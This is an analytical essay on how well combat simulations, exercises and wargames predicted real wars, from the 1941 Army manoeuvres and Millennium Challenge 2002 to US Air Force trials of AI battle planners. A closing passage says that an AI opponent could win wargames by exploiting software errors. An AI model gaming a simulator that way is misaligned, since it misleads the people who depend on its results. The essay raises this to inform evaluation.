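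This leads to the square law, b(B₀² − B²) = r(R₀² − R²), where B₀ and R₀ are the starting numbers. Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 500 equally good Red soldiers until no Red soldiers are left. Blue then has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, survivors. In Lanchester's linear law, losses depend on the product of both sides' numbers, as when troops fire blindly into an area and hit more people if more are there. Under that law, Blue would have only 500 survivors from the same battle.

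The choice of law strongly affects which concepts a search program selects. With a two-to-one advantage, Blue loses 134 soldiers under the square law and 500 under the linear law. A search in a square-law simulator would therefore favour concepts that mass troops in one place, even if massing helps much less in real battles.

War records have not settled which law is right. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that the square law matched the battle of Iwo Jima. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, found that the linear law fitted the German offensive of December 1944 and the Allied response. But *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), which used data from the entire campaign and added air sorties, concluded that neither law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, extended the comparison to daily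 data from Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) uses the words "They failed" to sum up the tests on the two battles.

The results also depend on which troops the analyst counts. Bracken found that individual Allied soldiers were more effective than German ones when the data covered only combat troops, but equally effective when the data included support troops. At Kursk, the equations fit considerably better when the data include only the forces actually engaged, which a planner would have to guess before a battle.

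Davis and Blumenthal (1991) write in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the raw ratio of forces has historically borne no relation to who won, but that the data make sense once a model adjusts for terrain, preparation, organisation and training. The values of some of these factors may be unknown until the battle is over, so such models can be better at describing past battles than at predicting new ones.

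### Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects casualty forecasts made as the United States and its coalition partners prepared to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. In September 1990 the press reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded, apparently from Defense Department computer models. In December military medical staff reportedly expected 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. As late as mid-February 1991, the Army's personnel command forecast 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

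Biddle (1996) reports in *Victory Misunderstood* that 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died in the 1991 Gulf War, including 148 Americans. By his account, the best published forecast was too high by a factor of three, and most by a factor of more than ten.

Independent analysts came closer than the officials. Joshua Epstein used a mathematical model to predict between 1,049 and 4,136 American deaths. The political scientist John Mearsheimer compared the quality of the two armies without a quantitative model and correctly predicted fewer than 1,000, though the actual number was only about a seventh of that limit.

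Some quantitative methods did better than others. In *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Anderson says that planners at the US Third Army, who worked from AirLand Battle doctrine, greatly overestimated both the casualties and the length of the war. Anderson finds that the forecasts Trevor Dupuy's organisation made from historical data were far more accurate.

Some of the error in the official estimates came from the plan they were based on. The earliest estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps and a Marine force, whereas the coalition eventually sent two Army corps around the Iraqi flank after more than five weeks of bombing. But the estimates stayed high after the plan changed. Medical and personnel staffs also have good reason to prepare for a bad outcome, since having too many hospital beds does much less harm than having too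 few, so their figures may not have been their best guesses.

### Refighting 73 Easting

On 26 February 1991, three troops of an American armoured cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm, near a map line called 73 Easting. According to Biddle, the three troops destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles, some while fighting off counterattacks. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier, and friendly fire probably destroyed a second vehicle. Biddle wanted to know why the American losses were so low.

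*73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992) describes an unusually detailed reconstruction of this battle, in which the attackers had 68 armoured vehicles. Engineers surveyed the site soon after the fighting, and analysts interviewed the participants and entered the data into a simulation. They then showed the participants the result, corrected the discrepancies and repeated the process. Analysts later loaded the battle into Janus, an Army combat simulation, and reran it with one or more conditions changed. Biddle identified two Iraqi mistakes. The defenders had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and their forward posts gave no warning of the attack.

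| Conditions in the simulation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly, but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get warning, but do not dig in properly | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get warning | almost 50 |
| No US thermal sights, both Iraqi mistakes | 16 |
| No US thermal sights, Iraqis get warning | 39 |
| No US thermal sights or air supremacy, both Iraqi mistakes | 40 |
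| US force arrives strung out, both Iraqi mistakes | more than 25 |

Correcting either Iraqi mistake alone made almost no difference, but correcting both raised American losses to more than 70 per cent of the force. American thermal sights could see through the sandstorm, but properly dug-in tanks stay out of sight until the attacker is close, so the sights lose their advantage in range. Iraqi crews had also learned from the bombing to shelter away from their tanks, which was disastrous only because nobody warned them of the ground attack. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons allowed a skilled army to punish mistakes much more severely than before. The same weapons would have achieved far less against a competent defence.

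In *The Perfect Enemy*, the political scientist John Mueller offers a different explanation, that a dispirited Iraqi army barely fought. He complains that American analysts tend to ignore the enemy when they assess a war. Biddle replies that the Republican Guard did fight, and even counterattacked at 73 Easting. He also points to the Army's National Training Center in California, where a mock enemy with simulated Iraqi-type tanks almost always beats American units in the tanks used to win the Gulf War.

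Biddle's reruns are simulations, and only the first row of the table can be compared with a real battle. In that row, Janus gave 2 American and 86 Iraqi losses, reasonably close to the record. Nobody can check the estimate that the Americans would have lost almost 50 vehicles to a better-prepared enemy. The comparison with the training centre supports the direction of the result, but not that number.

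### The "base of sand"

During the Gulf War, Paul Davis of the research organisation RAND and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, were finishing a critique of military modelling. Both were experienced model-builders. They called the Defense Department's approach "fatally flawed" and wrote that many of its models rested on a base of sand.

They complained mainly that the Department spent heavily on computers and networks but very little on finding out whether the models' assumptions about combat were true. They cited Rowland's work as a rare exception. Organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one faster, or because it matched the most senior officer's impressions. Ground models calculated losses in great detail but left command, tactics and strategy implicit in their data. Officers learned from some of the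 large wargames that an attack fails without a big numerical advantage, because the models underrated surprise and rapid manoeuvre. In November 1990, when Washington was considering an offensive against Iraq, most analysts' models dealt almost exclusively with American forces on the defensive.

In a 1975 RAND study quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), John Stockfisch called for a major shift of talent from building models to basic empirical work. In 1980 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, described the scientific understanding of what makes conventional forces effective as "relatively primitive".

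Davis and Blumenthal proposed an Office of Military Science to fund historical research, experiments and comparisons between models, but they did not want it to certify models centrally. The word "validation" also troubled them because it suggests a precision that a social science cannot offer. Dupuy was more comfortable with the term in *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (1990).

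Official procedure has become more formal since then. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, first issued in 1996 and since revised, separates validation from verification, which checks that the program does what its designers intended, and accreditation, the decision to accept the model for a particular use. The organisation that will rely on the results makes that decision, much as Davis and Blumenthal wanted. A military standard from 2008 adds templates for documenting each step. These rules make an office state a model's purpose and the evidence supporting it, but they cannot supply data on kinds of war that have not occurred.

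The evidence seems to have improved much less. Army analysts tested one campaign model, CEM, against the Ardennes records. The Dupuy Institute's 2019 account calls this one of the few real validations done outside the institute, and adds that the Army's analysis centre no longer uses CEM. Nobody had used the Kursk database to validate a model. In an article on casualties, the institute says the Army has no approved tool or formal method for estimating them, despite the errors of 1991. In *Combat Modeling Issues*, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver credit the Department with recognising that its next generation of models had to represent sensors and command systems, but they found that much of the other debate was still only about labels.

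The Dupuy Institute specialises in historical combat data, so it has an interest in calling for more of it. In December 2018 Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer published an article on combat modelling that the institute acknowledges was partly a rebuttal of its 2017 criticism.

### Whether a fixed correction would work

If real performance were always, say, a quarter of simulated performance, planners could divide by four and trust the result. The Sparrow is a good test of this idea because Higby gives its record, along with that of a few other radar-guided missiles, across several wars:

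| User and war | Shots | Kills | Kills per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Vietnam, 1965–68 | 321 | 26 | 8% |
| United States, Vietnam, 1971–73 | 276 | 30 | 11% |
| Israel, 1973 | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Israel, 1982 | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| United States, Gulf War, 1991 | 88 | 24 | 27% |

A forecast of one kill for every ten shots, based on Vietnam, would have been wrong by a factor of four or five for the Israeli wars, though the Israeli samples are small. The missile improved over these years, but that does not explain the variation within the Gulf War, in which Air Force F-15Cs scored 23 kills with 67 Sparrows while Navy and Marine fighters scored one with 21. Higby attributes the better results of 1991 mainly to radar aircraft that tracked the whole battle and to equipment on the F-15C that helped to identify targets. Iraqi pilots also failed to take evasive action. Sources disagree even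 about a single war. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, an article republished by the Washington think tank CSBA, gives the Sparrow a 51 per cent hit rate in 1991, perhaps because it counts shots differently.

Lowering tank crews' peacetime accuracy to allow for the stress of battle can be a correction in the wrong direction. At 73 Easting, American crews hit with 182 of 215 shots, or 85 per cent, which was better than the peacetime standard on the proving ground. Marking down their accuracy would have made the Gulf forecasts even more pessimistic.

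Corrections are more promising for individual parts of a model. The Sparrow's fuze worked 73 per cent of the time in fleet firings and 74 per cent in combat, and the combined figure for the control system and missile fell only from 37 to 34 per cent. Practice firings by ordinary squadrons using ordinary missiles therefore predicted the hardware's wartime performance quite well, and a simulator should use their results instead of the manufacturer's. The crew's success rate fell much further, from 96 to 68 per cent, when the target was a pilot trying to survive. No single correction factor can account for that drop, because its size depends on the enemy's skill. Planners can at least rerun a winning concept against a Red that digs in, posts sentries and evades missiles, as Biddle did with the Iraqi brigade, to see how much of the victory remains.

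## Exercises and wargames compared with the wars that followed

Analysts can compare a missile's hit rate on the range with its hit rate in combat, but operational concepts rarely produce such figures. An army tries a concept in an exercise or a wargame, adopts it or drops it, and some years later fights an enemy who may be unlike the one in the game. The US Army's tank destroyers are an unusually clear case because the exercise rulebook, the doctrine that followed and the battle reports all survive. In most other cases it is harder to tell whether a bad result came from the model, from changes to the plan or from commanders who ignored the game's results.

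### Tank destroyers in the 1941 manoeuvres

After German armoured divisions defeated France in 1940, many American officers came to fear the tank more than the facts justified. *Seek, Strike, and Destroy* (Gabel, 1985) mentions reports of 6,000 German tanks, when the real number was about 2,200. Lesley McNair, the general in charge of training the ground forces, thought antitank guns were the answer. He thought it wasteful to use a $35,000 medium tank to destroy another tank when a gun costing a fraction as much could do it. The resulting concept kept most of the guns out of the front line, in mobile groups that would race to wherever enemy tanks attacked and destroy them with massed fire.

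In August 1941 McNair ordered the creation of three such groups, each with three battalions, for the largest field exercises the country had ever held. In Louisiana that September, they belonged to the army that faced two armoured divisions. Antitank guns thwarted the tanks almost every time, and McNair said the mobile gun defence gave "promise of marked success". According to Gabel, however, only one of the nine battalions fought a major action against tanks in the two weeks. Most of the tanks that the umpires ruled destroyed had fallen to guns that belonged to the ordinary divisions and stayed roughly in place.

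The umpires worked from the U.S. Army's *Umpire Manual* (1941). An amended version allowed a 37-mm antitank gun to knock out a light tank at up to 1,000 yards and a medium tank at up to 500. Even heavy machine guns in the infantry's weapons companies could stop a light tank at 1,000 yards. The umpires counted a gun as lost only if an armoured vehicle reached it before being ruled out of action. Officers of the Armored Force complained that these rules favoured the guns.

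Combat later showed that they were partly right. In Tunisia the 37-mm gun was effective only against the sides and rear of most tanks, and only at less than 400 yards. The 500-yard rule was therefore roughly right for shots from the flank, but it did not distinguish between a tank's side and its much thicker front, or allow for heavier tanks. The gun was useless at almost any range against the German Tiger, which American troops met in Tunisia.

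But the rules also allowed umpires to treat a gun as neutralised if mortars, artillery or soldiers on foot attacked it. Tanks therefore had a much better chance when they advanced with infantry and artillery, but in 1941 the American armoured divisions tended to send them in alone. The guns succeeded partly because the tanks were badly handled and partly because the rules were generous to the guns.

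The November manoeuvres in the Carolinas produced the concept's greatest success. A mixed force called TA-1, which included an experimental battalion of self-propelled guns, found a tank regiment stranded miles behind the lines near Albemarle, North Carolina. TA-1 attacked at 06:15, blocked every escape route and drove its guns into the camp. The regiment had no infantry with it and could do little but charge. In one six-day exercise, the two armoured divisions lost 844 tanks. This was 82 more than their full complement, which was possible because the umpires returned destroyed tanks to action at midnight.

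Jacob Devers, the head of the Armored Force, said, "We were licked by a set of umpire rules." The Armored Force still took the defeat seriously and gave its divisions more infantry. Nobody reviewed the antitank forces in the same way, because they had apparently won.

The Army had largely decided before the results were in. On 18 August, weeks before the Louisiana exercise, a staff planner named Andrew Bruce estimated that an army of 55 divisions would need 220 antitank battalions. In late November the War Department ordered the first 53, which it now called tank destroyer battalions. A few days later it moved the divisions' own antitank battalions into the new force, although they were the units that had proved their worth in the exercises.

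Bruce's staff finished the new force's manual by June 1942. It described enemy tanks as attacking in large masses at top speed, much as American tanks had in 1941. Gabel thinks the ambush near Albemarle was probably the manual's model operation. The Army had designed a concept to beat its own tanks as they had fought in the exercises. A search program that learned from the umpires' decisions would probably have produced the same concept.

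### Tank destroyers in combat

Seven tank destroyer battalions fought in North Africa between November 1942 and May 1943. The German tanks they met rarely charged. They crept forward, stopped while their crews searched the ground through good binoculars, and moved on. Infantry and artillery stayed close by, and hidden antitank guns covered the tanks. An American gun crew that drove out to attack was likely to come under fire from several directions. The American infantry also had too few effective antitank weapons, so commanders broke up the battalions and put their companies and platoons in the front line.

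The Germans attacked these scattered units in February 1943, in the battle of Kasserine Pass. They overwhelmed one company along with the armoured force it was supporting. Near the town of Sbeitla, some crews tried to change position under fire, as their manual recommended, but ended up fleeing in disorder. About a week after the offensive began, other tank destroyers helped tanks and artillery halt it.

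The battle nearest to a fair test of the concept was at El Guettar on 23 March, where a complete battalion faced about 50 German tanks. The battalion fired and moved as the manual prescribed, turned the tanks back and reported destroying 30. It lost about 20 of the 28 gun vehicles it had in action, and a company that came to help lost 7 more. Gabel found no other case in North Africa or Italy in which a united tank destroyer battalion stopped a concerted tank attack.

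Defenders of the concept blamed the equipment and the commanders who had split up the battalions. The equipment was poor, since most of the vehicles at El Guettar were half-tracks carrying a gun designed in 1897. But the concept did not work with better vehicles either. In December 1944 the Germans attacked through the Ardennes with ten armoured divisions, the kind of massed assault for which Bruce and McNair had created the force. The tank destroyers were again scattered among the infantry and never gathered into the large groups that the manual described, yet in small groups they accounted for 306 German tanks.

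The vehicles were also useful as artillery and for supporting infantry attacks. After the war, senior officers reviewed 49 battalions that had fought in Europe and found that they had destroyed an average of 34 tanks and self-propelled guns each. The officers still recommended abolishing the tank destroyers as a separate force. Gabel judges that the weapon succeeded despite its doctrine, because soldiers worked out better uses for it in the field.

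In the thesis *Doctrine and Its Use 1939-1943*, Knell (2019), a US Army major, judges the pre-war planners more favourably. Knell argues that their wider policy of keeping specialised units in a central pool and lending them to divisions worked at Kasserine, where reinforcements arrived in time to stop the German advance, although the units at the front had run greater risks. Gabel and Knell can both be right. Pooling specialists may have been sensible for an army that had to cross an ocean, but sending guns to hunt tanks without infantry was a mistake. Whether the 1941 exercises validated the doctrine therefore depends on which part of it is meant.

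### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military tested a concept called rapid decisive operations. The idea was to defeat an enemy quickly by attacking whatever held its leadership, forces and economy together, instead of wearing down its army. US Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the test the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations. The test cost $250 million and combined live troops with 42 linked simulation programs.

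*Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by an analyst at the command, gives the hypothesis that American forces of 2007 should be able to win quickly against a determined enemy of 2007 if their headquarters was better organised and used effects-based operations and an "operational net assessment". General Mattis later shelved effects-based operations. An operational net assessment is a detailed analysis of the enemy as a system of connected parts.

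Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red, which represented a country like Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had chosen Van Riper personally and announced that Red could win. Blue opened with an ultimatum to surrender, and Van Riper decided to strike first. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signalled aircraft with lights, so that Blue could not listen in.

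In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officers involved, describes the attack. Red fired missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats loaded with explosives raced at the fleet. Nineteen American ships sank, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper said the attack took "five, maybe ten minutes".

Kernan had the simulated ships refloated because real paratroops and marines were waiting to practise a landing, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. According to Van Riper's secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the controllers then counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They had based the number on how many ships Blue needed to continue. The government released part of the report in 2024, and it is now available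 from the National Security Archive.

Red faced more and more restrictions. Under one set of rules, Blue could start a fight at night but Red could not. From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. They also forbade Red to use chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough troops to capture four islands, the controllers made the defenders of two of them surrender. Blue's sensors failed to find the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers gave Blue his location every day until Blue killed him on 9 August, as scheduled.

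Van Riper had given up command by then and stayed on as an adviser. He concluded in his report that the scenario had been scripted to give Blue a quick victory. Kernan and other officers denied any rigging. But Zenko quotes an admission in the command's 752-page final report, which became public years later, that controllers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

Kernan had practical reasons for what he did. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing transcript, he explained that a real commander facing a contaminated landing zone would have waited or landed somewhere else. The exercise had about 17 days and a limited choice of training areas, so neither was possible. Restarting a game under such limits is reasonable, and it gave thousands of troops the training they had come for. However, because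 the controllers had arranged Blue's victory, it was no longer evidence for the concept.

### How far Red's victory depended on the simulation

Red's opening strike took place in a simulator with serious faults, though it has become a popular example of a cunning enemy defeating expensive technology.

Kernan described two faults in the simulation. The first was that the software moved the simulated fleet to match the real ships, which had to stay in fixed lanes near the American coast, out of the way of commercial traffic. Ships that would normally have fought from over the horizon were suddenly just off Red's shore, and Red attacked at about that time. The second fault was in the ships' missile defences. The Navy's model suited the open ocean, and in a busy shipping area it began firing at civilian traffic, so the staff switched that part of it off.

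If these faults decided the battle, Red exploited the simulator much as EURISKO did, though perhaps without knowing it. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on the blog Naval Gazing, argues that Van Riper had no basis for claiming a victory under such conditions. It also repeats an allegation by the naval analyst Stuart Slade that Red summoned some of its forces from nowhere and that its small boats would probably have sunk under the weight of their missiles. The post acknowledges that the accounts conflict and that there is no good way to choose between them, and it notes that the official report does not blame the software for the loss of the fleet.

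Van Riper's report describes a related fault that left some of Blue's missiles unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The fault was discovered after a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had judged which ships the missile hits would sink. The officer then removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which reduced the number of ships lost by one, the cruiser *Antietam*.

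That recount is good evidence that the air-launched missiles made little difference. It doesn't settle the larger question, because most of the hits evidently came from missiles fired from land or ships, and working defences would have stopped some of those too. The recount also left the fleet where the software had put it. The obvious test would have been a rerun with the ships over the horizon and their defences switched on, but no such rerun appears in these accounts.

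Other artificial conditions helped both sides. The controllers skipped the part of the scenario in which Blue's forces sailed into the Gulf. Red therefore could not lay mines or attack them on the way, but it had a fleet within reach when play began. Blue had weapons that did not yet exist, and fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the Navy could have owned by 2007.

Some of the evidence against Blue's concept holds regardless of how many missiles got through. The operational net assessment was supposed to help Blue's staff anticipate the enemy's actions. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's concept work and could see both sides' plans, told reporters that Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea" that an attack was coming. Bell, the Blue commander, had sensed it, but without help from the tool under test. According to Van Riper's report, Red had rehearsed the strike the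 day before with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Blue did not react.

So the figure of nineteen ships is unreliable, and a better simulation might have produced a much lower one. The surprise is well established, since officers on both sides describe it.

### What the command claimed to have validated

According to Zenko, officials told the press that the experiment had validated all 11 of its major concepts, but in September Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward for approval. He still believed in effects-based operations, but said that "it ain't ready yet", and that the tools for the operational net assessment did not exist. Myers considered the experiment a success, but he also listed effects-based operations and the operational net assessment among the ideas that needed more work. He acknowledged that American forces could not yet carry out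 rapid decisive operations on the desired scale.

The two that went forward were apparently a permanent joint headquarters staff and a group that linked military commanders with civilian agencies. The command could learn something about both from the exercise, even with a scripted enemy. When one army corps left for Afghanistan shortly before the start, the permanent staff moved to its replacement and, by Kernan's account, did in days what had previously taken weeks or months. An office can learn from such an exercise whether its software works and its people can cooperate, but after 29 July nobody was testing whether their decisions would beat an enemy.

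The same confusion could easily arise with an AI-designed concept. If a staff finds a planning tool fast and convenient in an exercise, officials may describe the plans it produced as validated too.

### Iraq, Lebanon and the end of effects-based operations

Zenko writes that the scenario reminded most participants of the plan to invade Iraq that American officers were drafting that summer. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later asked Kernan what lessons from the experiment the military should apply in Iraq.

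The invasion began in March 2003, and American troops took Baghdad in about three weeks. In that sense, the scripted half of Millennium Challenge forecast the war better than Red's opening strike did. But the war did not show whether an attack like Van Riper's would have worked, because Iraq had almost no navy and attempted nothing like it. The war was a better test of the idea that a quick blow against a country's leadership and forces would produce the desired political result. The government fell, and American troops then fought an insurgency for years.

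Jones suggests that Red's victory foreshadowed the low-tech resistance that followed, but the resemblance is loose. Although both enemies used cheap weapons and avoided communications that Americans could intercept, sinking a fleet in ten minutes is very different from wearing down an occupying army.

Israel's war against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006 was closer to what the concept's supporters had in mind. Israeli commanders had adopted some of its ideas and hoped that precise air strikes would break Hezbollah's ability and will to fight. After 34 days Hezbollah was still firing rockets into Israel. But Israel's ground forces were also poorly prepared, so the war cannot show how the concept would have worked with better-prepared forces.

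On the third day of that war, an anti-ship missile hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* and killed four sailors. The missile was reportedly a C-802, a type that Red had also possessed in 2002. The crew had not activated the ship's missile defences because the navy did not expect Hezbollah to have such a weapon. The fleet's defences had also been off in Millennium Challenge, because of a software problem. A single hit is weak evidence that Red could have sunk nineteen ships, but it is a reason not to dismiss everything that followed from the software fault as impossible.

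In August 2008 Mattis, who by then led Joint Forces Command, told it to stop using effects-based operations and the operational net assessment, citing Israel's experience in Lebanon among his reasons. In the 2002 experiment, the assessment had failed to warn Blue's staff of the most important event, and the command had concluded that the tool needed better technology.

### Russian invasions in two sets of games

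In 2014 and 2015, RAND ran a series of wargames about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. David Shlapak and Michael Johnson reported in 2016 that Russian forces in the games took at most 60 hours to reach the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital. They recommended that NATO keep about seven brigades available to defend the region, three of them with heavy armour.

RAND researchers revisited those games after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because the Russian army appeared much less capable than it had been in the games. It struggled with supplies and coordination, and withdrew from the Kyiv region after about five weeks. A map wargame can easily leave out such problems, because units usually arrive where players move them.

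But speed was not the main difference, because Russian ground troops reached Hostomel, on the edge of Kyiv, on the second day of the invasion. RAND had measured the advance on Tallinn and Riga by the time taken to reach the cities' outskirts, and by that measure the attack on Kyiv was going well. A program that scored plans the same way would have rated the Russian plan highly, because most of Russia's difficulties came after its troops reached the outskirts.

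The war in Ukraine is also an imperfect test of games about the Baltic. Ukraine had a far larger army than the three Baltic states and much more room to retreat, while a war in the Baltic would involve NATO's air forces. The war is better evidence about how well the games portrayed Russian competence than about whether seven brigades would be enough.

A wargame played at Marine Corps University shortly before the invasion of Ukraine came closer to what happened. James Lacey, Tim Barrick and Nathan Barrick described it in March 2022, in the first days of the war, and its opening moves closely resembled the real ones. The players' task was easier in one respect because Russia had already massed its troops in plain view, so they were working out a specific campaign against a known opponent rather than testing a concept for an unknown war years ahead. The game is also a single success, and its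 designers would have had much less reason to publish it that week if it had been badly wrong.

### The wargames before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive

Ukrainian, American and British officers held eight major tabletop wargames to plan Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, the *Washington Post* reported that December. In the best case, Ukrainian forces in these games reached the Sea of Azov, roughly 100 kilometres from the front line, in 60 to 90 days and cut off the Russian troops in the south. The actual offensive began in early June, and six months later Ukraine had advanced about 19 kilometres, according to the *Post*.

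On the main southern route, planners expected the leading troops to cover nine miles on the first day and reach the village of Robotyne. Instead, the troops ran into dense minefields and came under artillery and helicopter fire, and Ukraine did not secure the village until late August.

American planners can reasonably point out that Ukraine did not carry out the plan they had recommended. They wanted it to attack in mid-April and concentrate on the southern route. Ukraine waited for more equipment and training, then divided its forces among three parts of the front. The delay gave Russia several more weeks to lay mines and dig trenches. The advice based on the games may therefore have been sound.

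This defence is more convincing for the campaign as a whole than for its first days. Fighting on three routes instead of one helps explain why Ukraine ran out of fresh troops, but it is harder to see how it made an advance expected to take one day last nearly three months. The planners also seem to have expected too much of new brigades, many of whose soldiers had never been in combat.

The best case was not a forecast either. The *Post* reported that American intelligence agencies gave the offensive only an even chance of success because of Russia's layered defences. If the officers who ran the games had published the full range of results, readers could check whether it included an advance of 12 miles. Without that range, the best case mostly shows what the officers hoped for.

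Some reports say that a Ukrainian brigade also rehearsed its attack in KORA, a German constructive simulation. If it did, the rehearsal could be valuable evidence, because such programs record their assumptions about mines, artillery and losses. Analysts would need those assumptions and the predicted result to learn anything from comparing the rehearsal with the attack. Without them, a successful rehearsal followed by a failed attack could equally mean that the simulation modelled minefields badly, that its information about the Russian defences was out of date, or that the session was meant for training, not prediction.

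### Flawed models and ignored warnings

In the best-known case of an ignored warning, Japanese officers played the Battle of Midway as a wargame before fighting it in 1942, and lost several aircraft carriers in the game. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle. American aircraft then sank four Japanese carriers in the actual battle.

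In the Midway wargame, the play produced the right warning and people overruled it. The tank destroyer exercises of 1941 were closer to the opposite case, because nobody suppressed a result. The umpires applied their rules, the guns won, and the Army believed the score. A few observers noticed that the mobile groups had hardly fought, but the score itself gave no cause for alarm. Millennium Challenge combined both problems. Red's strike provided a real warning about Blue's intelligence and a false or exaggerated one about the number of ships. The command had good grounds for doubting the second warning, but it also played down the first.

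More automation would help with one of these problems. If a program judged every clash, no umpire would have to worry about offending a superior officer, and the program's records would make later changes to the result easier to spot. Automation would not correct rules that overrate a weapon, and it might make warnings easier to ignore. An AI opponent playing thousands of games would find many surprising ways to beat Blue, some of them by exploiting errors in the software. Officers who have seen several such victories turn out to be errors may well dismiss the next one without checking it.

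These cases cannot show how often exercises mislead, because people remember spectacular failures more than exercises that correctly found an ordinary plan workable. There are known successes, including the US Navy's games between the world wars, which helped its officers prepare for a campaign against Japan. To estimate a failure rate, historians would need a list of every concept a country tested over some period, compiled without regard to what happened in the next war.

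Supporters of almost any failed concept can also say that nobody carried it out properly. American commanders broke up the tank destroyer battalions, and Ukraine departed from the plan it had rehearsed. This excuse is sometimes fair, as when a government delays an attack for reasons unrelated to the concept. But if capable commanders repeatedly abandon a concept in combat, the exercise probably left out whatever makes them do it. Commanders in Tunisia broke up the battalions because their infantry needed guns at the front, and the practice continued in France and the Ardennes under different officers and with better vehicles.

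## What tests of AI planners and AI opponents have measured

Combat eventually tested the US Army's tank destroyers against the enemy they had trained to beat. No armed force has published a comparable test of a plan written by AI. Experts have graded such plans, simulators have scored them, and soldiers have tried the software that writes them. Researchers have also begun to use AI as the enemy in wargames, but they disagree about whether a language model can play that role convincingly.

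### The Air Force's planning sprints

The best-known figures come from a series of US Air Force experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies typically get about two weeks to build planning tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compares the battle managers' results with and without the tools. It said that the tools in the first experiment, in 2025, made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people make. Later experiments used harder tasks.

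| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose the weapons to strike given targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write plans that combine air, sea, space and cyber forces | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, choose weapons and write plans, one after another | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time |

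Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from the DASH-2 numbers that AI was 400 times faster at producing plans. People produced one every 320 seconds, and the software produced one every 0.8 seconds. The wait for a complete set of plans fell by a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. His figure may include the time people spent reading and choosing, which would make it more useful to a commander.

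Some of the DASH-2 plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the mistakes were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and he said fixing one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

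The number of plans makes such errors harder to manage. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of those 300 would be unusable. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each plan would need 50 minutes to check all 300, three times as long as people took to write three plans. The tools ranked their suggestions, so people would look only at the first few. The error rate among those few therefore matters much more than the overall rate, but the Air Force published only the overall rate.

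DASH-3 produced the most favourable comparison for AI. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain faced problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. People's plans were viable less than half the time. Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and people forgot parts of them while the best tools did not. The company with the winning tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could read them.

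In war, tired people also face unfamiliar problems, so the comparison has some relevance. It is good evidence that software can keep track of many constraints when people are overloaded, but weaker evidence about how AI would compare with an experienced staff working on familiar systems. Such a staff would surely get more than half of its plans right.

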